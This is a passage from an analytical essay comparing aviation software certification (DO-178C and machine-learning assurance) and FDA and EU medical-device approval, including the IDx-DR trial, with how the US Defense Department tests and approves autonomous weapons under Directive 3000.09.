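Cases 2 and 6 differ only in A, and the result changes from yes to no. The result also changes between cases 2 and 4, which differ only in B, and between cases 3 and 4, which differ only in C.

Level B requires only that the whole decision be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, and cases 1 and 8 would do that. But if the programmer had typed "and" in place of "or", so that both legs had to be compressed, the program would still give the right answer in both cases. Case 2 exposes the mistake because the faulty program does not deploy the reversers when it should.

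The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with *n* separate conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. With ten conditions, that can mean as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer wrote the rule to require exactly one leg to be compressed, the program would pass all four tests with complete coverage. But it would prevent the engines from reversing whenever both wheels were on the ground, as they are after every normal landing. DO-178C guards against this by having testers start from the requirements, and any sensible tester would include a normal landing. The coverage figure then shows which code those tests did not exercise, but it loses most of its value if a team writes tests just to raise it.

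### Qualifying the tools

Engineers use software tools to write and check flight software, and those tools may have faults too. DO-178C requires a developer to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for its job.

The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. A program that generates flight code from a diagram could insert an error into the aircraft's software. If the code is level A and nobody checks it separately, the generator needs evidence nearly as strong as that required for the flight software itself. A program that measures test coverage can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it needs much less evidence. Developers rarely qualify the compilers that translate source code into machine code, because they test the translated program anyway.

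In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed the same principle for tools that use AI. An AI tool may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on the output without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is convenient for drafting tools, because a company can use a model it doesn't understand as long as it checks the results properly. However, careful checking may take up much of the time the tool saved.

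### Correct code and wrong requirements

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. The crew expected a crosswind and touched down on the right wheels first, about nine seconds before the left. The A320's software did what its designers had specified and kept the thrust reversers shut until both main landing gear legs were compressed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. Investigators also criticised the crew's decisions and the weather information they had received.

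Tests based on that requirement would have confirmed that the reversers stayed shut with one leg off the ground. This illustrates the main criticism of DO-178C, which is that its evidence can show that code matches its requirements but not that the requirements are right.

The standard's defenders can point to its safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. Verification relies mostly on code review, automated analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures to the earlier stage of validating the requirements, and give the 737 MAX as an egregious example. In two crashes that killed 346 people, its automatic trim responded to a single faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Nobody had properly dealt with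 the chance of such a failure or the danger it posed.

The record is impressive, though it depends partly on how people label failures. They can call almost any software error a requirements error if the requirements were supposed to cover it. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its computers had sent bursts of false data, and the flight-control program's filter could not handle their timing. Engineers could call that a missing requirement or a flaw that testing should have caught.

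Defenders also reply that DO-178C covers only part of the work. Two companion standards, which the engineering body SAE International revised in 2023, cover the aircraft and its systems before anyone writes software requirements. ARP4754B covers how engineers develop a system and check that its requirements are correct and complete. ARP4761A describes how to do the safety analyses used to grade each failure and check that backups are independent.

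This is a fair account of how the work is divided, and blaming the software standard for a bad system requirement would be unreasonable. But the 737 MAX also went through a system-level safety assessment. Such assessments depend on someone thinking of the dangerous case, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis even harder than writing good safety requirements. The evidence for this stage is therefore weaker than the evidence for the code. A ministry that says it has verified its targeting software has shown only that the software does what the designers wrote down, not that they described the right targets. The civil record suggests that the serious mistakes will be in those descriptions.

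### Components that learn from examples

Everything described so far assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do, but nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels make up a runway. Engineers instead train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers are mostly right.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why neural networks undermine the usual evidence. A person can't interpret a network's weights, so there is no useful way to trace a requirement to the weights that implement it. Coverage also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, and a single picture can produce 100% coverage. The three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to certify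 such products, so they are describing an obstacle to their own employers' business.

Regulators' main answer is to treat the training data as carefully as DO-178C treats requirements. Under what EASA calls learning assurance, developers define the conditions in which the neural network will work, then show that their data covers those conditions and is correctly labeled. They keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. They must estimate how well the network will perform on pictures it has never seen, and check that small disturbances do not greatly change its output. They must also show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

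EASA has got furthest with general rules, though they are not final. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released broader draft technical guidance, which covers systems that can operate with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August.

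Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept no learned components at software levels A or B, and at other levels only those that developers train beforehand on labelled examples.

The industry's own standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324, is late. A joint committee of the two bodies has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft on 27 October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. The Air Current reports that it will also apply only to models that stop learning before they go into service.

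The FAA has preferred to start with individual products. It keeps existing methods where they work and settles new questions case by case, starting with functions that can do little harm. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, is a strategy and does not contain detailed certification rules. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement for the end of 2024 that would ask companies to disclose their use of AI early. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on any subject.

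One early product is a small neural network from Collins that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose it as a trial partly because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, and the software is level D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, the conditions in which it would work and its test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the rules. This is progress, but neural networks fit most easily at level D, because DO-178C does not require developers at that level to review source code or measure how much of it their tests exercised. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already argued that a learned component could meet the level D objectives.

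The FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and includes too little about the finished model. The agency wants developers to measure the model's expected error, how confident they can be in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. But using such measurements to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take the same 340,000 years of testing as for ordinary software, and the model has no readable code to review instead.

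Researchers are looking for a way around this. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies an approach called Overarching Properties to a learned system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. The developer has to argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The advantage is that the developer has to defend the requirements as well as the code. But this is research on an example, and neither the FAA nor EASA has a general route for approving a learned component at level A.

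### Flight controls and target recognition

Armed forces already use DO-178C for much of their flight software. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) requires developers to identify the worst credible effect of a software failure and meet the objectives for the software level that matches it. DASA's *Aviation Software* names DO-178C as the way to do this. It also describes British rules that accept the civil standards and an American handbook that allows a programme to combine DO-178C with MIL-STD-882E. A fighter's flight software may therefore have the same kind of evidence as an airliner's.

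Airworthiness rules deal with danger to the aircraft, the people in it and the people it might hit. They deal much less with whether the aircraft can tell a missile launcher from a crane lorry. This gap is unusually clear in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, in which three Airbus Defence and Space engineers, De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, apply a draft of ED-324 to two imaginary systems.

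The first system helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight by finding the receiving aircraft in camera images. Their safety assessment puts it at level D. The second system finds military vehicles, weapons and infrastructure in a drone's infrared images and reports them to an operator, who decides what to do. That system is level E, the same as an airliner's in-flight entertainment system.

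The engineers reason that target recognition doesn't inherently affect safety, since a person makes the decision. They still recommend the full learning process because the mission depends on good results. Level E is understandable for airworthiness, because a wrong label will not make the drone crash, but the analysis leaves out the people in a wrongly labelled lorry. MIL-STD-882E counts unintended deaths, so the same software could need in-depth safety tests under that standard. When a supplier says its drone's software meets DO-178C, an assessor should ask which functions that covers and at which level.

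The example also shows the kind of error that ordinary checks would find in a targeting system. The engineers first require the system to work in deserts, mountains, cities, coasts and forests. The more detailed requirements list snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities instead, each of which must make up 20% of the images. The training and test sets would therefore contain no desert images. A reviewer who traced each requirement forwards would catch the omission. Without such a review, a real system might pass all its tests and then be used in a desert war.

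Tracing would not reveal a second omission. None of the listed data requirements calls for images of civilian lorries, buses or ambulances, and the targets include communication towers and airfields, which are often civilian. The requirements do give exact proportions for images of military vehicles, infrastructure and weapons, and 16% of the images must contain no target. Some must contain decoys. Since no higher requirement mentions civilians, the links between requirements and data are complete. To find the omission, someone would have to ask whether the requirements themselves were right.

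De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that secrecy makes this harder. A military customer may not tell the developer exactly where and how it will use the system, so the developer may collect the wrong data. They also propose using synthetic images where real ones are scarce. By DO-178C's logic, the simulator that produces them is a tool that could hide an error. If it draws every launcher with a hot engine, the network may pass its tests and then miss launchers that have been parked overnight. Developers should have to qualify the simulator, for example by comparing its images with real ones in each kind of terrain.

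DO-178C grades flight control software by the harm a failure could cause and sets more objectives as the harm gets worse. No public standard appears to do the same for target recognition. Directive 3000.09 leaves programmes to decide how much verification and testing is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial remedy from other dangerous industries. Where engineers can't get strong evidence about a component, they surround it with a simpler one that they can check thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the simpler component a guard, and they compare the alternative, relying on adjustments to the AI model itself, to a fox guarding the henhouse. Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues that engineers should pay more attention to using AI safely and less to making the AI itself safe.

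A weapon could have a guard that blocks any attack outside a set area, after a set time, or within a certain distance of a listed hospital. Engineers can write those rules down, trace them to code and test every condition, so the guard could meet the level A objectives even if the recognition software could not. It would prevent some of the worst mistakes. But a guard has to measure what it limits without relying on the component it is guarding. To check whether a target is a launcher or a lorry, the guard would need its own way of telling them apart, such as a second sensor that the same disguise doesn't fool. Without one, it could keep attacks inside the permitted area but could not stop the weapon from mistaking a lorry for a launcher there.

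## Producing the evidence for medical devices

The FDA can ask how well medical software trained on examples works on patients once it is finished. That is closer to the question about a weapon than most of what DO-178C covers, but the amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's route to market.

### The three American routes

In 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law, a new device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory data are often enough for clearance. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, and the chain of predicates can go back to products sold before 28 May 1976, when the law changed.

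A maker asks for De Novo classification when its device has no suitable predicate. It has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, given the general rules for all devices and any special controls the FDA adds. If the FDA agrees, it classifies the device as a new type, and makers of later devices of that type can use the first one as their predicate.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence, nearly always including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. The FDA also usually inspects the factory. A competitor can't get its own device approved by showing that it is similar to the approved one.

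The FDA "approves" only devices that have been through premarket approval. It "clears" a 510(k) device on the basis of a comparison with an older product. Suppliers and even medical journals often call all of these devices FDA-approved, which makes it sound as if the FDA had judged a cleared device on its own.

### Notified bodies and the EU's AI rules

Most medical devices go on sale in the European Union without review by a public agency. The maker of a device above the lowest risk class hires a notified body, usually a private testing company that a national authority has designated. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical file and the clinical evidence, and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

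European makers can also argue that their device is equivalent to another company's, but for implants and the highest-risk devices they generally need a contract giving them access to that company's technical file. They must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for those devices. For most other devices, outsiders will find nothing like the FDA's decision summaries.

Medical AI will have to comply with the EU's AI Act as well as the device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the act treats AI as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. That covers most AI devices. Their makers will have to meet requirements for data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Those requirements were due to start in August 2027, but the EU amended the act in June 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been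 published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted these requirements to be set only in the device rules. It did not succeed, although the European Commission can limit duties that merely duplicate those rules. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that legislators have made little use of almost two years.

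The argument may reopen soon. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that the same proposal would end fixed five-year recertification. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the device rules. None of this will affect weapons, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

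### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx, an Iowa company, built its program so that an ordinary doctor's office could test for this damage.

On 11 April 2018 the FDA granted IDx's De Novo request, making IDx-DR the first device that could diagnose without a clinician reading the image. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The software's intended use is to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy automatically, within the limits on patients and camera described earlier.

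An operator takes two pictures of each eye. Once these pass the quality check, several algorithms look for known signs of the disease, such as small bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A final algorithm combines their findings into one of two results, either that the software detected more than mild disease or that it did not.

IDx gave the FDA much of the paperwork that an aircraft developer would produce, including a hazard analysis, requirements, links from requirements to design and tests, and a list of unresolved faults. It also ran a trial, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. Existing staff at those sites, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the pictures after four hours of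 training.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company, so the trial had to be designed to keep the company away from the results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the images and results, and did any maintenance itself. Certified photographers took second, more detailed pictures of each patient with a different camera. Readers at a University of Wisconsin centre graded these without knowing what the software had reported, and their grades were the standard for judging the software.

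For 819 of the patients, the researchers had both a grade and a result from the software.

| | Disease, according to the reading centre | No disease, or only mild |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test finds, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The better-known figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the 90.7% specificity figure is adjusted for that.

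A nurse who uses IDx-DR is relying on a judgment that an outsider can reconstruct. The FDA's summary specifies the kinds of patients and users the device is meant for. IDx agreed on the pass marks with the agency before the results came in, and people outside the company determined which participants were ill. The summary also shows what the judgment doesn't cover. For example, IDx offered no data on children, so nobody has judged that the software works for them.

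### What passing meant

The pass marks were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software exceeded both. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 88.3% to 92.7%, well above the pass mark. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a few points below 85%.

The trial's formal test was less demanding than its pass marks. To pass it, the data had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and they did. The pass marks were the performance the researchers planned for when they calculated how many patients they needed. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case for the 40 people without a usable grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, above the formal test's 75% threshold but below the pass mark.

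None of this is improper, and anyone can check it because the figures are public. A defence ministry could just as truthfully say that a system "met its 85% requirement" and leave the same doubt. It would then be useful to ask what failure rate the test ruled out.

An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory set of pictures. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to several changes. The clinic staff took poorer pictures than professionals would, and the reading centre's wider, three-dimensional images showed damage that the software's pictures could not. The trial also took patients as they came into the clinics, which left less room for favourable selection. All three changes have military counterparts, so an accuracy figure from a developer's own image library probably overstates the accuracy a crew would get in the field.

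Earlier studies had found that eye specialists examining patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies tested other patients, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a test that misses one case in eight could still be worth having.

How often a positive result is correct depends on how common the real cases are, as it does for a weapon searching through traffic. In the trial, where about one person in four had the disease, 73% of the positive results were correct. If the same software screened a group in which only 5% had the disease, about 30% of the positive results would be correct. The FDA's special controls require makers of such devices to report these proportions as well as sensitivity and specificity.

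The FDA accepted the software's errors for reasons specific to this disease. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case the software missed. A healthy person with a positive result only has to see an eye specialist. A weapon that wrongly identifies a target may kill someone before anyone can correct the error, so the 87% and 90% figures can't be used to decide what is acceptable for weapons.

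The trial also did not measure whether anybody's sight improved. This omission is common, according to the 2026 review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The defibrillator trial described earlier showed why outcomes matter as well as correct identification.

### Clearance by equivalence

The FDA's evidence for IDx-DR was strong partly because the device had no predicate. The 510(k) route can require much less evidence, and small differences between each device and its predicate can add up to a large one. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices. Metal debris damaged the tissue around some of these hips, and the maker, DePuy, recalled its ASR models in 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted them in about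 93,000 people worldwide.

Nearly all AI devices in the United States have come through the 510(k) route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of them to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

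A recall may only involve a software fix or a new warning, so the product can stay on the market. The timing figure overstates the share of recalls that come early, because many of the devices had been on sale for only a year or two and their later recalls had not yet happened. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up as a limitation.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 study of 903 devices, found that most of the recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but so had most of those never recalled. It included too few devices from other routes to show that another route would have done better.

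In June 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of the same 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those whose public documents did not make clear whether there had been one.

Much of the difference in those raw figures may come from the kinds of device involved. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the estimated recall rate was 39% higher for devices with missing information about clinical studies, with a range from 16% lower to 252% higher. These data therefore do not prove that untested devices fail more often, although that may well be true.

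Their most frequent finding, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people used the device in ways its maker had not expected. A larger trial of the intended use would not necessarily have prevented those problems, but a trial with ordinary users, like IDx-DR's, might have exposed some of them.

The case for keeping the 510(k) route is mostly practical. A company that makes a scanner slightly faster or quieter should not have to repeat a trial if that would delay the improvement and doctors would learn little from it. About 94% of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues studied had no recall. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to replace the route, but the FDA kept it. The committee did not conclude that the devices already on sale were generally unsafe.

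The 510(k) route can also produce good evidence when the FDA requires it. The special controls the FDA wrote for IDx-DR require clinical performance data for every later device of that type. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, a rival eye test, as "substantially equivalent" in November 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the device's maker, but a trial sponsored by the maker is still far stronger evidence than a bench comparison.

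This suggests that comparing a new device with an older one is mainly a problem when nobody tested the older one properly. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring trials on patients or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second seems better suited to modest changes, because patients get the improvement and the maker still has to produce the evidence.

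The 2023 directive's rule on substantial changes to an approved weapon also tests equivalence. Officials have to compare a variant with the approved weapon, not with the latest variant, which should prevent a chain of comparisons like the ASR hip's. But this protection depends on the quality of the evidence for the first weapon and of the written record of what the reviewers approved.

### The military operational test

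The American armed forces' closest equivalent to the IDx-DR trial is the operational test. By law, a major weapons programme generally cannot go into full production until it has finished one. Contractors' staff may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation then reports to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.

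Section 3 of the Department of Defense's directive requires testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review and those in programmes the director's office does not oversee. Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed, and repeated cyberattacks by testers. For weapons that use AI, developmental and operational tests must show that the AI is "robust according to design requirements".

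These are sensible demands, and some go beyond what the FDA asked of IDx, whose system didn't face patients trying to deceive it. But Section 3 leaves the design requirements to each programme, so a programme can set weak requirements and easily meet them. It also doesn't require anyone to freeze the software during a test or to hide the system's output from the people who score the results.

The armed forces can test more strictly than this, as the Navy did with its Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned, partly submerged craft that could follow a planned route while towing a sonar. It is only a partial parallel, because it carried no weapon and people on the ship examined the sonar data. Before the formal operational test, the Navy ran trials against a requirement of 75 hours between mission failures. In August 2015 the Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, reported an average of 18.8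 hours and no statistical evidence that reliability was improving. His office also found, in its public annual reports, that crews using the sonar mistook more harmless objects for mines than the Navy's limit allowed. The Navy stopped buying the craft in 2016.

| | IDx-DR trial | Section 3 of the directive | Minehunter trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass marks fixed beforehand | Yes, in discussion with the FDA | Left to each programme | Yes, in the Navy's requirements |
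| Truth known | Outside experts graded every patient they could | No rule | Yes for the sonar, because testers laid the practice mines |
| Product frozen during testing | Yes, by an outside firm | No rule, but later changes need testing | No, the Navy upgraded the craft between trials |
| Results published | Yes, with confidence intervals | No duty to publish | Yes, in summary |

A military test can have a better reference standard than a clinical trial. The readers in Wisconsin had to interpret pictures and sometimes disagreed, but a tester who parks a launcher on a range knows that it is a launcher. Choosing what else to put on the range is harder. IDx's patients came from the clinics, and they included people with cataracts and other conditions that made their eyes hard to photograph. On a range, the testers decide how many civilian lorries, ambulances and burnt-out wrecks to show the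 system, so they can know what every object is and still learn little about how the system would perform in a real town.

A test also needs enough cases. IDx's statisticians calculated beforehand that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. Firing 831 missiles to test how well a seeker recognizes targets would be too expensive, but testers can carry the seeker past targets on an aircraft and record what it would have attacked. A few live firings can then check the rest of the weapon.

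Pass marks should be fixed before testing, because afterwards everyone knows which ones the system can reach. The test director's judgment can still reasonably go beyond them. The director has to decide whether a unit can do its mission with the system, and a system may miss a badly chosen mark and still be useful, or meet every mark and fail in battle. The FDA combines fixed marks with broader judgment. It weighed IDx-DR's benefits and risks as a whole after the software had passed its marks.

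The military's best excuse for doing less concerns publication, because a table of the vehicles a seeker confuses would help an enemy deceive the seeker. The test office already puts many performance figures in classified reports, and for 2021 it also gave Congress a fuller edition of its annual report than it gave the public.

But a ministry that keeps its results secret can still be open about its procedure. IDx registered its trial publicly, which made it harder to hide a bad result or change the question later. Before the first trial, a ministry could give an auditor or a legislative committee a sealed test plan stating the pass marks, the mix of targets and the number of runs. After the test, the auditor or committee could publish whether the ministry had followed the plan and whether the system had passed, without revealing which objects it had misidentified.

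## Making the approval decision independent

A sealed test plan lets outsiders see whether a weapon passed. That is of little use if the official who reads a failing result can't refuse the weapon, or would damage their own career by refusing it. Civil regulators have the legal power to refuse a product, but many of the people who check products for them receive a salary or a fee from the company they are checking.

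### Company engineers who sign for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals. For example, an engineer at an aircraft maker designs a bracket, and a colleague with delegated authority reads the test report and finds, on the FAA's behalf, that the bracket meets the rules. The FAA used to appoint these people one by one, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Since 2005 it has also been able to authorise a company to choose and manage them. At the time of the two 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had roughly 45 people.

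The case for delegation is strong. The people who best understand a new kind of wing usually work for the company that invented it, and the FAA could not hire enough of them. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also frees the agency's engineers to look at what is new in a design. Critics of the system have to explain why airline travel became much safer over the decades in which company staff made most of the findings.

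The case against delegating approval to a company's own employees is that the company still sets their pay. In 2020 the House transportation committee published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the staff with delegated authority reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. Over time, a regulator that delegates nearly all the easy findings may also end up with nobody who can check the difficult ones, because engineers learn to judge those by making easy ones.

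Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but it changed who controls the delegates. The FAA must now approve each new delegate and assign its own specialists to advise them. Supervisors who interfere with the delegates' work face civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it checks the maker's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

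The act ordered an expert panel to examine the results. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who is laid off first. Rules against pressure are hard to enforce when managers can apply it by giving slightly smaller raises.

The FAA's ability to take back a delegated power may be a better protection. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing's staff issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

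### Fees for reviewers

FDA reviewers are federal employees, and the agency restricts their investments in the companies it regulates. But since 2002 device makers have paid fees that help fund the reviews. In fiscal year 2025 the standard fee was $540,783 for a premarket approval application and $24,335 for a 510(k). The maker pays whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take its application to a rival agency.

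The industry's influence is more indirect. Congress renews the fees every five years on terms that the FDA negotiates with the industry, including deadlines for decisions. The agency aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. Reviewers can meet the deadline by rejecting an application, but a reviewer who is short of time may find it easier to drop a doubt than to document it.

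Some evidence of this comes from medicines, which have a similar system. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. Defenders of the fees point out that slow reviews harm patients waiting for a good product, and that the agency had too few reviewers before the fees.

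The European system creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the maker both chooses and pays its notified body. A strict notified body can lose customers to a lenient one. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. The maker filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits beforehand. When French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the maker's implants. TÜV Rheinland argued that the maker had deceived it too, and that its job was to audit the quality system, not to test implants.

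The EU's 2017 device rules still let manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess them, but require those bodies to inspect them unannounced at least once every five years. National authorities also examine the bodies more closely and can withdraw their designation. For a weapon, an assessor should ask who chose any "independent" reviewer and who could have replaced it. A contractor that hires its own safety consultant has roughly the relationship that Poly Implant Prothèse had with TÜV Rheinland.

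### Three approvals at the Pentagon

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, with one change of member between the two reviews. All three must approve each time. If any one of them refuses, the department does not develop or field the system, according to a flow chart in the directive.

A working group supports them and includes people from the general counsel's office, the operational test office and the department's chief AI office. The Department of Defense's text requires all the group's members to be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. The group was new in 2023. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped draft the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one.

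The panel has wide discretion. As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which weapons need the extra review, though many people inside and outside the department believe it bans certain weapons. Unlike an FAA official, who can refuse a certificate by pointing to the rule the aircraft broke, a Pentagon official who refuses a weapon mostly has to defend a personal judgment that the risk is too high, against colleagues who want the weapon.

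Two of the possible reviewers also have jobs that give them reasons to approve. The research under secretary promotes new military technology, and the acquisition under secretary buys it. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996. In May of that year, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics thought the agency had been too lenient with a growing airline. Later that year, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation.

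The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon. A company that sells a weapon makes money even if the weapon works badly, but an armed force has to fight with it. Unreliable weapons lose battles and kill the troops beside them, so military reviewers have their own reasons to reject them. Those reasons are weaker when a weapon works well for its own side and its errors harm strangers.

### Weapons that skip the panel

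The exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences and non-lethal weapons all depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. Skipping the senior review is sensible for the missile-defence guns discussed earlier. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is wider than it looks, because it covers any such weapon that the department doesn't intend to operate autonomously in any mode. Tan points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. His example is the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, says can carry out a whole mission. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Nobody outside the department knows how it classified the Altius, but a weapon used in that way could qualify for the exemption. If so, the senior reviewers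 would not examine a capability that the department could later start using by changing its procedures.

The directive has some protection against this. Commanders need the senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption. A general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count as a target group that an operator has selected. Prototypes count as fielded once troops use them in operations, so a programme can't avoid the review by calling its weapon an experiment. The acquisition rules must require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

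But the text is unclear about who makes that decision. The working group advises on it when a service asks. In a 2023 analysis with Harvard's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch wanted the department to identify the person or office responsible. This matters because a programme manager who can declare a weapon exempt has more influence over the outcome than any of the three senior officials.

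Under Section 4, any of the four officials who might sit on the panel can ask the deputy secretary for the urgent-need waiver, and the directive does not define urgency. On a plain reading, the testing rules in Section 3 and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply if the waiver is granted.

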